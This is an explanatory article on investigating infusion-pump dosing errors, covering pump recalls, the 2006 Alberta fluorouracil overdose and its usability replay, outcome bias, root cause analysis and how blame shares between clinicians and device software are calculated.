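The nurse who programmed the pump had a spotless record and had set up such pumps at least 50 times a year since 1996, so the team thought lack of training was an unlikely explanation. In several earlier reports, too, users had probably accepted the first concentration the pump offered.

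The team then estimated how often this killed patients. They found five to eight reported deaths from misprogramming of this model between 1988 and 2000. The range reflects possible double counting. Studies had found that hospitals report only 1.2% to 7.7% of adverse events, so they scaled up:

5 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 65 deaths

8 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 667 deaths

The estimate of 65 to 667 deaths covers 12 years, or roughly 5 to 56 deaths a year. The manufacturer said that 22 million patients had used the pump, which gave a risk of death between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000. Thimbleby and Cairns later misquoted the 12-year totals as deaths per year in the United States.

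The range is wide, and the true figure could still fall outside it in either direction. The estimate is too high if hospitals report deaths more readily than other harm, and too low if doctors attributed some overdoses to other causes. Most of the reports came from the United States, so it is also too low if many of the 22 million patients were elsewhere. It also rests on the assumption that programming errors caused the incidents in the original reports, which is hard to establish. The estimate is good evidence that the same mistake killed more than a handful of people, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

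Some clinicians disagreed about the lesson. One wrote to the journal that an alert, well-trained nurse was the last line of defense and mattered more than the programming error. Half an hour before the patient was found without a pulse, a nurse had been unable to rouse her but took no further action because the patient's vital signs seemed normal. This clinician's view and the original lesson can both be true. The Veterans Health Administration, which had done 69 root cause analyses of events involving PCA pumps, told the AAMI summit that pumps with a built-in monitor of exhaled carbon dioxide could have prevented more than 60% of its adverse events with these pumps. Such a monitor can warn that breathing is failing whether the cause is the pump, the nurse or the cassette.

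### What the FDA found in 2010

The FDA came to blame design more broadly. Its white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) cites about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009. Of the manufacturers' 87 recalls in that period, 14 were Class I, meaning a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and 70 were Class II, meaning that any harm was likely to be temporary or reversible, or that the chance of serious harm was remote. AAMI puts the number of reported deaths at 710.

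The agency accepted that user error might have caused some events, but concluded that many appeared to come from flaws in design and engineering, which could cause harm directly or lead users to make mistakes. The most commonly reported problems were software defects, confusing interfaces, and mechanical or electrical failures. The problems occurred across manufacturers and pump types.

The FDA did not say what share of the 56,000 events was due to design, and it could not have worked this out from the reports. Baird went through three years of them and found that basic facts were often missing, even for serious incidents. The recalls are better evidence, because in each one a manufacturer had identified a problem with its own product.

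Until then, the FDA had mostly dealt with pump failures one at a time. In April 2010 it published draft guidance that asked manufacturers for much more before they could sell a new or modified pump, including detailed design and engineering information and an explanation of how they had reduced the risks at each stage, from design and manufacture to maintenance and use. Manufacturers were also to test each pump's design for its intended setting, such as a hospital or a home, so that problems with the interface would show up before sale. The FDA planned to turn the recommendations into a regulation that manufacturers would have to meet or match. Its *Infusion Pumps* page now lists the guidance among its resources for industry.

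The manufacturer of a newer pump should be able to show investigators how it tested the interface and whether those tests included the task that went wrong, such as entering a decimal or choosing a concentration. If test users made the same slip and the manufacturer left the screen unchanged, the nurse's error was foreseeable.

### How often is it the pump?

The share of wrong infusions attributed to the pump depends on who collects the cases. Jamison notes that hospitals rarely send ECRI cases of obvious misprogramming, so ECRI's investigators mostly see damaged and misloaded pumps. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) analyzed 70 Class I recalls of infusion pumps from 2001 to 2017 and found that component failure was the main direct cause. This is unsurprising, since manufacturers issue recalls for problems with the pump rather than for nurses' errors.

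Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority started instead with medication errors that involved a pump. It found 1,004 of them at 132 hospitals in 2018, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning. Most did no harm, but 22% involved a high-alert drug, one that is especially dangerous when something goes wrong. The total is fewer than eight errors per hospital for the year, probably because staff seldom report them. Because the study began with medication errors, it may also have missed pumps that delivered too much on correct settings. An investigator can't use any of these collections to work out how likely it is that the particular pump being examined was faulty.

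### When the software is the stated cause

A recent recall shows how a software fault can look like a nurse's mistake. On April 29, 2026, ICU Medical told hospitals that, under certain conditions, its Plum Solo pump might not display a soft-limit alert before the clinician confirmed the settings and started the infusion. The FDA recorded the cause as "Software Design Change". An investigator who knew only that the dose was above the soft limit would assume that the nurse had seen a warning and overridden it. To find out whether the pump displayed the alert, the investigator should look for it in the log and then enter the same settings on a pump with the same software.

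The fault can also begin before anyone touches the pump. In November 2025 the same company warned users of its drug-library software that the summary of changes had stopped working properly for some customers after they migrated a library. The FDA gave the same cause. A pharmacist who relied on the summary could miss a wrong limit, and every pump that received the library would then apply it.

Hospitals should repeat the search for recalls in the months after an incident, because a manufacturer may not yet know about the fault when the hospital first checks. A late recall may justify reopening a case closed as "user error".

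Some recalls involve both a clinician's slip and a software defect. In March 2026, AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* reported two faults in the Ivenix pump's software. According to MedTech Dive, one could freeze the screen if a clinician entered a rate with two leading zeros and then pressed "back" or "OK". This could interrupt a running infusion. Such an interruption requires both the extra zero and the defect, so each is a but-for cause.

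## Testing whether other clinicians would make the same dosing error

After investigators establish that the pump worked and that a nurse entered the wrong rate, they still need to find out whether another competent nurse with the same order, label and pump might well have made the same error. If so, retraining or replacing the first nurse will do little to protect the next patient.

### The substitution test

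The substitution test is the usual way to judge whether other clinicians would make the same dosing error. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) presents the test and credits the idea to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the substitute would have been likely to act differently, given how events looked at the time. Johnston thought that if the answer is "probably not", blame would only obscure weaknesses in the system.

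Reason calls this a mental test and suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same or a similar error. The two questions set different standards. Suppose one in five nurses would make a particular mistake. A nurse who makes it fails Johnston's test, because a substitute would probably have avoided it, but passes Reason's, because few honest colleagues could be sure of avoiding it. Investigators should choose between the questions before they collect any answers, because many dosing errors are ones that only a minority of competent people would make.

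A clinician is not necessarily to blame for a dosing error that others would have avoided. Reason gives the example of a technician who miswired a signal box before the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A well-trained technician would have done better, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason attributes the underlying problem to the system.

The answers to both questions are opinions. A hospital can instead run a trial in which comparable clinicians do the same task and someone counts the errors. Asking for opinions is quicker, but the people who answer usually know that the patient was harmed.

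### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Knowing the outcome distorts judgment in two ways. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent four written cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. Every doctor read the same account of each patient's care, but the researchers randomly varied whether a doctor read of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of the doctors who read no outcome rated the care as adequate, as did 88% of those who read of a good outcome, but only 44% of those who read of a bad one. The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The average estimate was 32% among those who knew that one had occurred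 and 15% among those who read no outcome.

Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a bad outcome is weak evidence that the risk was high. But the doctor in the case did not have that evidence when choosing the treatment, so it should not count against the choice. The effect seems to be small when care is excellent. Ratings hardly changed with the outcome in a headache case that the researchers had picked for its excellent care. But investigators seldom apply the substitution test to such care.

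The bias also affects people who assess clinicians professionally. In the experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors gave the same decisions an average score of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three fictional incidents, including a wrong dose, along with an investigation's findings, and varied only the harm to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. The shift was small, perhaps because participants had already read about the contributing factors. The recommendations changed more. Of the 71 healthcare staff, nine chose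 a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, and 18 did when the patient died. Among the 41 patient-safety experts, the number rose from six to ten. These numbers are small, but they give no reason to think that the degree of harm doesn't influence experts.

Hiding the outcome would help, but colleagues may still disagree. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short films of non-fatal incidents to 449 health workers and community representatives in Spain. Participants classified the behavior as honest error, at-risk or reckless, and 48.4% of their answers matched the researchers'. The researchers chose their answers by consensus, so some mismatches may be the researchers' mistakes. Even so, a verdict from three or four colleagues may depend heavily on whom the investigator asks.

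### Four days of chemotherapy in four hours

ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) describes the death of a 43-year-old woman in August 2006 and a trial that investigators in Canada ran afterwards. The woman had advanced cancer of the nasopharynx, the part of the throat behind the nose, and her doctors expected the treatment to work. They ordered 5,250 mg of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, to run over four days through a pump she could take home.

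The pump needed a rate in milliliters per hour. The order did not give one, so the nurse had to work it out:

5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg per day

1,312.5 mg ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 28.8 mL per day

28.8 mL ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL/h

The nurse left out the last step and got 28.8. The pharmacy's label seemed to confirm this, because it prominently showed the rate for 24 hours, 28.8 mL, followed by the correct hourly rate in parentheses. A rate of 28.8 mL an hour didn't look strange either, since other infusions in the clinic ran at similar rates. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion. The nurse also had four patients to disconnect and another to care for.

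A rough estimate would have exposed the mistake. The bag held about 130 mL, so at nearly 30 mL an hour it would be empty in four to five hours.

The nurse asked a colleague for a "chemo check". The colleague stopped on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, and did the sum mentally and on a scrap of paper. The colleague then confirmed the settings and locked the pump. Both nurses signed the administration record, which listed only the total dose, and that dose was correct.

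In an independent double check, a second person verifies the work without hearing from the first what the answer should be. ISMP Canada concluded that the check in this case was not truly independent, but it did not explain how the second nurse arrived at the same wrong rate. Both nurses had the same label in front of them, and if a number on it misled the first nurse, the second could easily have seen that number as confirmation.

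A pharmacist had earlier miscalculated while reviewing the same order, and the first label came out wrong. A pharmacy technician caught the mistake because the pharmacist's figure for the volume of drug did not match the computer's. That check worked because there were two calculations to compare. The nurses' check left no record of a second calculation, and the clinic did not require one.

The pump, an Abbott AIM Plus, accepted the rate of 28.8 mL per hour. It had no safeguard against an excessive rate, and its review screens repeated the settings without showing how long the infusion would last. The pump could have divided the volume by the rate and shown the two nurses that the infusion would take four hours instead of the four days they expected.

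The infusion began at about 2:30 or 3 p.m. By 7 p.m. the pump was beeping and the bag was empty. The woman went straight back to the clinic, but fluorouracil had no antidote. She died 22 days after the infusion.

### Five runs with the same pump and label

In November 2006, a human factors engineer (a specialist in how people use equipment) took the same model of pump and a copy of the label to a cancer clinic in Ontario. Six nurses completed five runs, because one had to leave halfway through a run and another took over. All six had used similar pumps but not this model. Each sat at a counter with the pump, the labeled bag, a calculator and some paper.

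In three of the five runs, the nurse entered wrong data:

- One typed 28.8 into a field for milligrams per hour, said "oops", and changed it to 54.6, which is about right in that unit.
- One tried to enter 1.2, the correct number of milliliters, into the same field. The pump refused it because the minimum was 5 mg an hour.
- One set 28.8 mL an hour, the same rate as in the fatal infusion, and never noticed.

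The testers gave the third nurse several chances to catch the error. An assistant playing the second nurse asked her to confirm the rate, and she did. Another tester asked whether 28.8 mL an hour made sense for about 130 mL over four days, and she said yes. She was shaken to learn afterwards that the rate should have been 1.2 mL an hour.

However, the testers had also helped her. She had first read the rate aloud as 28.8 mg an hour. They showed her the option for milliliters, and she entered 28.8 again. Nobody suggested the number, but they did point her to the unit that made it lethal. Without their help, she might have run the drug at about half the intended rate.

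The test is still good evidence that the design makes the error easy to make. A nurse in another clinic, sitting down and with no other patients to look after, took the same wrong number from the same label and defended it when questioned. It is therefore hard to argue that the mistake required a careless nurse or a hectic clinic.

Five nurses are too few to show how often nurses would make this error. One in five is 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the true rate were 0.5%, at least one nurse in a group of five would make the error about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 72%, no more than one would do so about 2.5% of the time. The clinic could therefore expect anything from one such overdose in 200 infusions to an overdose in most of them.

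A larger group would narrow the interval without making the conditions realistic. The participants included advanced practice nurses and an educator, who might make fewer mistakes than a newcomer. They had no other patients, and the testers had told them why they were there, which may have made them more careful. But the pump was new to them, which probably led to more mistakes. The clinic could have estimated the real error rate better by checking its pump logs for earlier four-day infusions and counting how many had started at the daily rate.

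ISMP Canada's description of root cause analysis includes the premise that "the outcome would be the same for any individuals involved". This assumes the answer to the substitution test. The usability test contradicts the premise, taken literally, because four of the five runs did not end with the fatal setting. By Johnston's standard, a substitute would probably have got the rate right, but by Reason's, a competent nurse could clearly have got it wrong. The second finding is more useful here, because a label that misleads even one nurse in 50 needs changing when the result can be fatal.

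### Sixteen causes and seven earlier deaths

ISMP Canada identified 16 causal factors, which fall into five groups, and made recommendations for each factor. It ranked the factors by priority but did not give them percentage shares, which would have misrepresented how they combined.

| Group | Causal factors | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Order, calculation and label (4) | No rate or volume in the order; a complex sum at the bedside; a needless 24-hour rate on the label; information that did not carry over clearly between order, record, label and pump | Put the rate and volume in the order; remove "mL per 24 hours"; match the label to the pump's terms and sequence |
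| Pump (2) | No safeguards or display of duration; confusing menus and terms | Use pumps with a fixed or maximum rate; ask manufacturers to display the duration; test pumps with four to six users before buying |
| Checking (4) | No truly independent double check; no set place for checks in nurses' routines; no rough estimate; no review of the settings while teaching the patient | Document separate calculations; teach estimation; try assigning checkers in advance; go through the settings with the patient |
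| Organization (4) | Different practices and pumps at two cancer centers; limited integration between them; little information about earlier deaths; little knowledge of safety design | Standardize procedures; link the ordering and pharmacy systems; publish the findings |
| Treatment (2) | Four days of the drug in one bag, alongside a single high dose of cisplatin, another toxic drug; no antidote or agreed treatment for an overdose | Study safer ways to deliver the drugs; develop treatment plans for overdoses |

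Before the investigators arrived, the clinic had taken the 24-hour rate off the label, added a brightly colored second label with the pump settings, and started keeping patients for an hour so that another nurse could check the pump. When the investigators visited, they watched one nurse set up an infusion and another check it. Both nurses read the rate from the original white label, and neither seemed to look at the new one. Removing the misleading 24-hour rate was probably a better fix than adding the second label, because it did not depend on anyone noticing the change.

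*Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) reports that the Alberta Cancer Board also decided to use elastomeric pumps for all fluorouracil treatment until portable smart pumps became available. An elastomeric pump squeezes the drug out of a stretched balloon at a fixed rate, so nobody has to program it. But staff can still pick the wrong pump. ISMP Canada's list of earlier deaths includes a patient who received a four-day dose in two hours because someone put the drug in an elastomeric pump that ran at 175 mL an hour instead of 2 mL an hour.

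That list came from a search of 231 incident reports, which turned up seven earlier deaths and one survivor. Reason also asks whether a comparable person *has* made the same kind of error, and past cases can answer that without a trial. But most of the cases on the list involved different mistakes. Three of the seven deaths involved the wrong pump, and in another, someone entered 83.3 mL an hour instead of 83.3 mg. The closest match is the survivor, whose pump ran at 48 mL an hour instead of 2, again 24 times too fast. That patient had received only a third of the planned cisplatin. The deaths are better evidence of how little room for error a four-day bag leaves than of how many other nurses would have misread this label.

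### Running a trial today

For a pump error, a hospital needs a pump with the same software and settings, the same label and a bag of harmless fluid. (For an ordering error, it can use a test copy of the ordering software.)

The participants should resemble the person who made the error. In the Alberta case, that would mean qualified chemotherapy nurses who were new to this kind of unit. If the local staff have heard about the incident, the participants should come from another hospital. Because the second nurse's check also failed, the nurses should work in pairs, with one programming the pump and the other coming from another task to check it.

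The investigator should describe the exercise as setting up an infusion, without mentioning the death or the suspect number. Participants can agree beforehand to hear the full purpose only at the end. The trial should include the interruptions and time pressure of the original shift, and testers should not help. It is also best to decide in advance what counts as the same error. A sensible rule would count a wrong rate that is still on the pump when the nurse presses start, and separately count errors that somebody catches before then.

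Staff may distrust the exercise. In *Using simulation to augment root cause analysis for patient safety incidents* (Burchell, MacPhee and Sinclair, 2024), hospital staff who were asked about replaying incidents raised the concern that managers would use the results to justify firing the people involved. The hospital should therefore keep names out of the results and should not ask the nurse under investigation to repeat the task. *Sim-SEA*, a recent pilot in pediatric emergency care, removes identifying details from incident reports and focuses on the conditions around the event.

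The number of participants depends on how rare an error the investigator wants to detect.

| Share of clinicians who would make the error | Chance that five participants include at least one | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

ISMP Canada recommends testing a pump with four to six users before buying it. That is enough to find a fault that causes half of users to make an error, but it will often miss one that affects a tenth. Showing that a new label reduces errors takes many more people. If the old label misled 20% of nurses and the new one 5%, a hospital would need to test about 75 nurses with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

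Published replays have been small. In *simulation based error prevention related to infusion therapy*, five clinicians replayed each of two incidents. Three of the five repeated the error in the first incident, which is strong evidence against blaming it on one person's carelessness. In the second, all five spotted the error, after 15 minutes on average. This is only weak evidence against whoever missed it originally, because a sample of five is too small to rule out that as many as 52% of clinicians would miss it.

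*Using simulation to improve root cause analysis of adverse surgical outcomes* reports that six or seven replays of each case revealed more system errors than conventional analysis had. Replays are therefore a good way to find possible causes, although a problem that appears in a replay may not have contributed to the original event.

A trial can clear a clinician much faster than it can implicate them. If one of the first few participants makes the same error without help and does not catch it, there is already good reason to examine the design. If none does, the investigator should continue to about 30 participants, because 29 without an error give 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten comparable clinicians would make it under those conditions.

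At that point, the error needs an explanation specific to the person or the day. The trial may have left out an interruption or a misleading remark from a colleague. If it did not, Reason would next look for gaps in training, selection or experience, and would consider negligence only if there were none. Even then, the error may have been an ordinary slip. A clinic that sets up 2,000 infusions a year can expect about 20 instances of a mistake that occurs in 1% of setups, and competent nurses will make most of them.

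When a trial is impractical, the investigator can at least ask colleagues without telling them the outcome. They should see the order, the label and the state of the clinic up to the moment before the error, and each should write down, alone, what rate they would set. Lea and colleagues call for research on whether hiding the outcome in this way makes investigations fairer. Trying it takes little effort, provided that the investigator does so before colleagues hear about the error.

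## Combining the causes, and why percentage shares mislead

An investigator may have a dozen findings about one overdose, such as a wrong calculation, a label that seemed to confirm it, a hurried check by a colleague, and a pump that accepted the rate. Managers will want to know how these combined to cause the overdose, which a careful investigator can usually explain. Someone will probably also ask what percentage was the software's fault, but simple arithmetic shows that this question has no single right answer.

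### From findings to a causal account

The investigator first has to decide which event to explain. After the fluorouracil overdose, ISMP Canada chose to explain the patient's death rather than the wrong pump setting. Its list of 16 causes therefore includes two, the design of the treatment and the lack of an antidote, that help explain why the overdose was fatal but not why the nurse entered the wrong rate.

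The next step is to ask what caused the event, then what caused each of those causes. ISMP Canada's team first identified three causes: the overdose, a treatment that put four days of a toxic drug in one bag, and the lack of any way to reverse the harm. The team then asked what had caused the overdose and found seven lines of causes, including the miscalculation, the label and the failed check. By asking further questions, it found causes away from the bedside. For example, the label did not suit the pump, partly because the pharmacy staff did not know how the pump worked and had taken no part in evaluating it.

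Each answer should link a cause to an effect, so that someone could test it. "Poor pump design" is too vague. ISMP Canada wrote instead that the pump had no programming safeguards and gave no feedback, such as the duration of the infusion, which made it less likely that anyone would detect the miscalculation. A hospital could test this by giving nurses wrongly programmed pumps, some with a duration display and some without, and counting how many nurses notice. Not all of the 16 statements are this testable. One lists limited knowledge of the culture of "high-reliability organizations" as a cause, and it is hard to think of a result that would refute it.

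Findings without an established link to the event belong on a separate list. Staff coded the fluorouracil incident as "moderate", so the reporting system did not alert senior managers, who learned of it 18 days after the infusion. ISMP Canada could not show that this delay changed the outcome. It also noted that the ordering software had no dose limits, but treated this as incidental. That was sensible, because the doctor had ordered the right dose, which a limit would not have stopped.

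### Root cause analysis and its critics

This method is called root cause analysis. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name implies a single root, and that hospitals too often produce a simple linear story as a result. A popular version called the "five whys" makes this especially easy. Suppose an investigator asks why the pump ran too fast and learns that the nurse left out a step in the calculation. Asking why again leads to the nurse's inexperience, then to informal training, and the hospital improves its training. Another investigator asks why nobody noticed the wrong rate, and ends up at the pump's display. Both investigators asked sensible questions, but they found different "roots". Card (2016) points out in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the technique's popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

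Hospitals also tend to choose weak remedies. Peerally and colleagues describe a patient who received the wrong lens during cataract surgery. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a new protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for another patient. Even when a remedy is good, the hospital may not carry it out. Estimates suggest that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of recommended actions.

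The most important objection for software is that investigators may stop at a cause that suits everyone taking part. A hospital can quickly retrain a nurse, but it cannot redesign a pump or rewrite a vendor's ordering screen. Peerally and colleagues warn that hospitals may therefore take on responsibility for problems that only a supplier could fix. An investigation that stops this way will understate technology's role even if nobody intends to protect the supplier.

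Recent evidence indicates that investigations do stop early. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 Australian investigations of very serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. The median investigation listed two contributing factors, and 23% listed none. Of the classifications the researchers assigned to these factors, 47% concerned people, and 32 investigations named only factors of this kind. Only 6% of the classifications they assigned to recommendations were "strong", meaning the change relied little on people altering their behavior.

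The researchers' "person" category included communication within teams and the patient's own condition, so the 47% figure does not mean that investigators blamed clinicians half the time. The study also does not show that root cause analysis was to blame, because only 39% of the investigations used it and the researchers did not compare methods. But in almost every report, the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, so an investigator's stated method is a poor guide to how far the investigation went.

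Defenders of root cause analysis reply that these are mostly faults in how hospitals use it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016), a newsletter written in response to Peerally and colleagues, accepts most of the pitfalls but calls root cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organization with a good safety culture. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tightened its version. Wong and Pawlicki's *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) describes two of the department's rules: every human error has a preceding cause, and breaking a procedure can never be a root cause. Peerally and colleagues also want to keep the method, but with professional investigators who involve patients and families more and analyze many incidents together.

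Defenders of root cause analysis have a good answer to the charge that it looks for a single root cause. ISMP Canada used the method, stated that the death had no single root cause, and addressed recommendations to pump makers and regulators. The method's results are harder to defend. Bowditch and colleagues note that there is little evidence linking any method of investigating health care incidents to less harm, so critics who prefer a different method have the same problem.

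### Which causes were decisive?

Once the investigation has produced a good list of causes, the usual test for each is whether it was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it if everything else had stayed the same.

In most of its 16 statements, ISMP Canada says only that something made an error more likely, or its detection less likely, which is easier to establish than but-for causation. The missing limit on the pump does seem to pass the but-for test, because a hard limit below 28.8 mL an hour would have stopped the infusion. It is less certain that the label passes, because the nurse had already calculated 28.8 before noticing the same number on the label and might have gone ahead without it.

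The but-for test gives only a yes or a no, and sometimes the no is absurd. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote was necessary, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that avoids this. They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor in question became decisive. If that number is *k*, the factor's degree of responsibility is:

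1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. Anything that was not a cause gets 0.

The measure fits people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a group game in which players counted triangles, where the measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple but-for test did. This supports the measure as a description of ordinary judgment, but it does not make the measure's result a share of the blame.

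### One overdose, three different shares

A simplified version of the fluorouracil overdose shows why percentage shares mislead. Suppose the patient comes to harm only if a nurse miscalculates the rate, a second nurse's check fails, and the pump has no limit. Changing any one of these would have kept the patient safe, so each is a but-for cause. Each is decisive without any other change, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 ÷ (0 + 1) = 1.

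The three figures add up to 3, so they can't be shares of responsibility. If they were, the pump and each nurse would all be 100% responsible. The hospital can still use the figures to see that fixing any one of the three causes would have prevented the error.

Shares that add up to 1 require a different rule, usually the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among those who produced it. The investigator imagines adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and in each order assigns the harm to the factor whose addition makes it occur. A factor's share is the fraction of orders in which it is assigned the harm. Here the harm occurs only once all three factors are present, so it is assigned to the last one added. Each factor is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of one third.

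The device's one-third share of the blame depends on the investigator's decision to count three factors. Another investigator might treat the two nurses as one factor, a human process that produced a wrong rate and let it through. A third investigator might list the misleading label separately, on the assumption that the nurses would have caught the mistake without it. The table shows how these choices change the shares, and what the pump's maker would pay towards a $1.2 million settlement if it were divided by those shares.

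| Factors on the list | Pump's share | Share for all technology | Pump maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation, failed check, pump without a limit | 1/3 | 1/3 | $400,000 |
| Nurses' combined error, pump without a limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | $600,000 |
| Miscalculation, failed check, misleading label, pump without a limit | 1/4 | 2/4 | $300,000 |

The facts, including the label, are the same in every row, but the first two investigators treated the label as part of the nurses' error. The pump maker's bill is twice as large in the second row as in the last because the investigators listed the causes differently.

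Under this rule, the pump maker can reduce its share by dividing the nurses' part into more steps, and the hospital can reduce the nurses' share by listing the pump's menu, display and missing limit separately. Adding a safety check can also distort the shares. If the hospital had required a third nurse to sign and that check had failed too, the pump's share would have fallen from a third to a quarter, although the pump would have been just as dangerous.

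The degree of responsibility does not have this weakness here. Every necessary factor scores 1 in every row, however the investigator divides them.

Giving bigger mistakes more weight does not necessarily fix the shares. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They feel that the first person should be held more responsible, and propose weighting the factors. But the porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so both are but-for causes, and the weighted formula still gives each a score of 1. (They give the unweighted score as 1/2, which seems to be a mistake.) Weights would be even harder to justify for an overdose, since there is no obvious unit for comparing a skipped division with a missing limit.

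### When either error would have been enough

The numbers are different when one error would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a pharmacy fills a bag with an opioid at ten times the intended strength, a nurse independently sets the pump to run ten times too fast, and either mistake alone would have killed the patient. By the but-for test, neither mistake caused the death, because without it the patient would still have died from the other one.

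Chockler and Halpern's measure handles this better. The pharmacy's mistake would have been decisive if the nurse had set the right rate. Because it takes one other change to make the pharmacy's mistake decisive, that mistake's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2. The nurse's mistake also gets 1/2. The Shapley values are the same, because whichever mistake comes first is enough to cause the death, and each comes first in half of the possible orderings.

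The degrees of responsibility add up to 1 here, but they don't in general, even when no factor is decisive. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, while the Shapley value gives each voter 1/11.

The pharmacist scores 1/2, lower than the nurse's 1 in the earlier example, only because somebody else also made a fatal mistake, not because what the pharmacist did was less serious. The hospital should learn from the two cases how much it has to fix. Correcting any one of the three factors would have saved the first patient, but saving the second would have meant correcting both mistakes.

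When one cause takes effect before another, the degree of responsibility can also depend on which cases the analyst chooses to consider. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that out because Billy never misses.

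None of these figures reflects what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations that person thought possible. Suppose the second nurse in the three-factor example skips the check, knows that the pump has no limit, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate is dangerously wrong. The nurse's degree of responsibility for the death is 1, but the degree of blame is 0.01. The degree of blame would be higher if the nurse should have known that such mistakes were common. The measure leaves out the nurse's intentions and alternatives, so it cannot settle whether the nurse deserves reproach.

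### Four methods for finding the factors

All of this arithmetic starts from a list of factors, which depends on where the investigator looks. Safety researchers have developed several methods to make investigators look beyond the bedside.

AcciMap, which grew out of Jens Rasmussen's work, arranges causes on levels, from equipment and surroundings up through staff and management to regulators and government. Arrows show which causes led to which. The investigator also maps the people and organizations responsible for safety at each level, so it is easy to see a level where nobody is listed.

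The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) and STAMP, the accident model it applies. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, clinicians and software are each meant to keep something within safe limits, using instructions, feedback and a mental or programmed picture of what is going on. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen without anything breaking. The CAST investigator diagrams who controls what, then asks why each person's action made sense at the time. Reports avoid phrases such as "failed to".

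HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a classification. *Causal analysis of radiotherapy safety incidents based on a hybrid model* describes its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* notes that later researchers added a category for factors outside the organization, which the original version lacked.

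SEIPS (the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) divides any work situation into six elements: people, tasks, tools, the physical environment, the organization and the world outside it. It works well as a checklist during a site visit.

In the fluorouracil case, the four methods would direct an investigator to different facts.

| Method | What the investigator would look for | What the investigator could miss |
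|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Why two cancer centers under one board used different pumps; why news of earlier deaths had not reached the clinic | What the nurses believed when they set and checked the rate |
| CAST | Why both nurses thought the rate was right, and what feedback could have corrected them; why the pharmacy never learned how the pump worked | The reasoning of people outside the hospital, such as the pump's designers, who may refuse interviews |
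| HFACS | The skipped step and the hurried check; the multitasking; the informal way the unit taught double-checking | The pump maker and regulators, in the original version; design faults that did not lead to an obvious unsafe act |
| SEIPS | The complex sum; the label and pump; the lack of a calculator at the workbench; the distractions | The order of events, and which of the many conditions made a difference |

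HFACS is the riskiest of the four for dividing blame between software and clinicians, because its first level consists of things that people did wrong. An investigator who runs out of time will have examined the nurses in detail but the pump only briefly. CAST is the best suited to software because investigators ask the same questions about people and programs: what they controlled, what information they had, and what was wrong with their picture of the situation. Asking these questions about the fluorouracil pump leads directly to the missing duration display.

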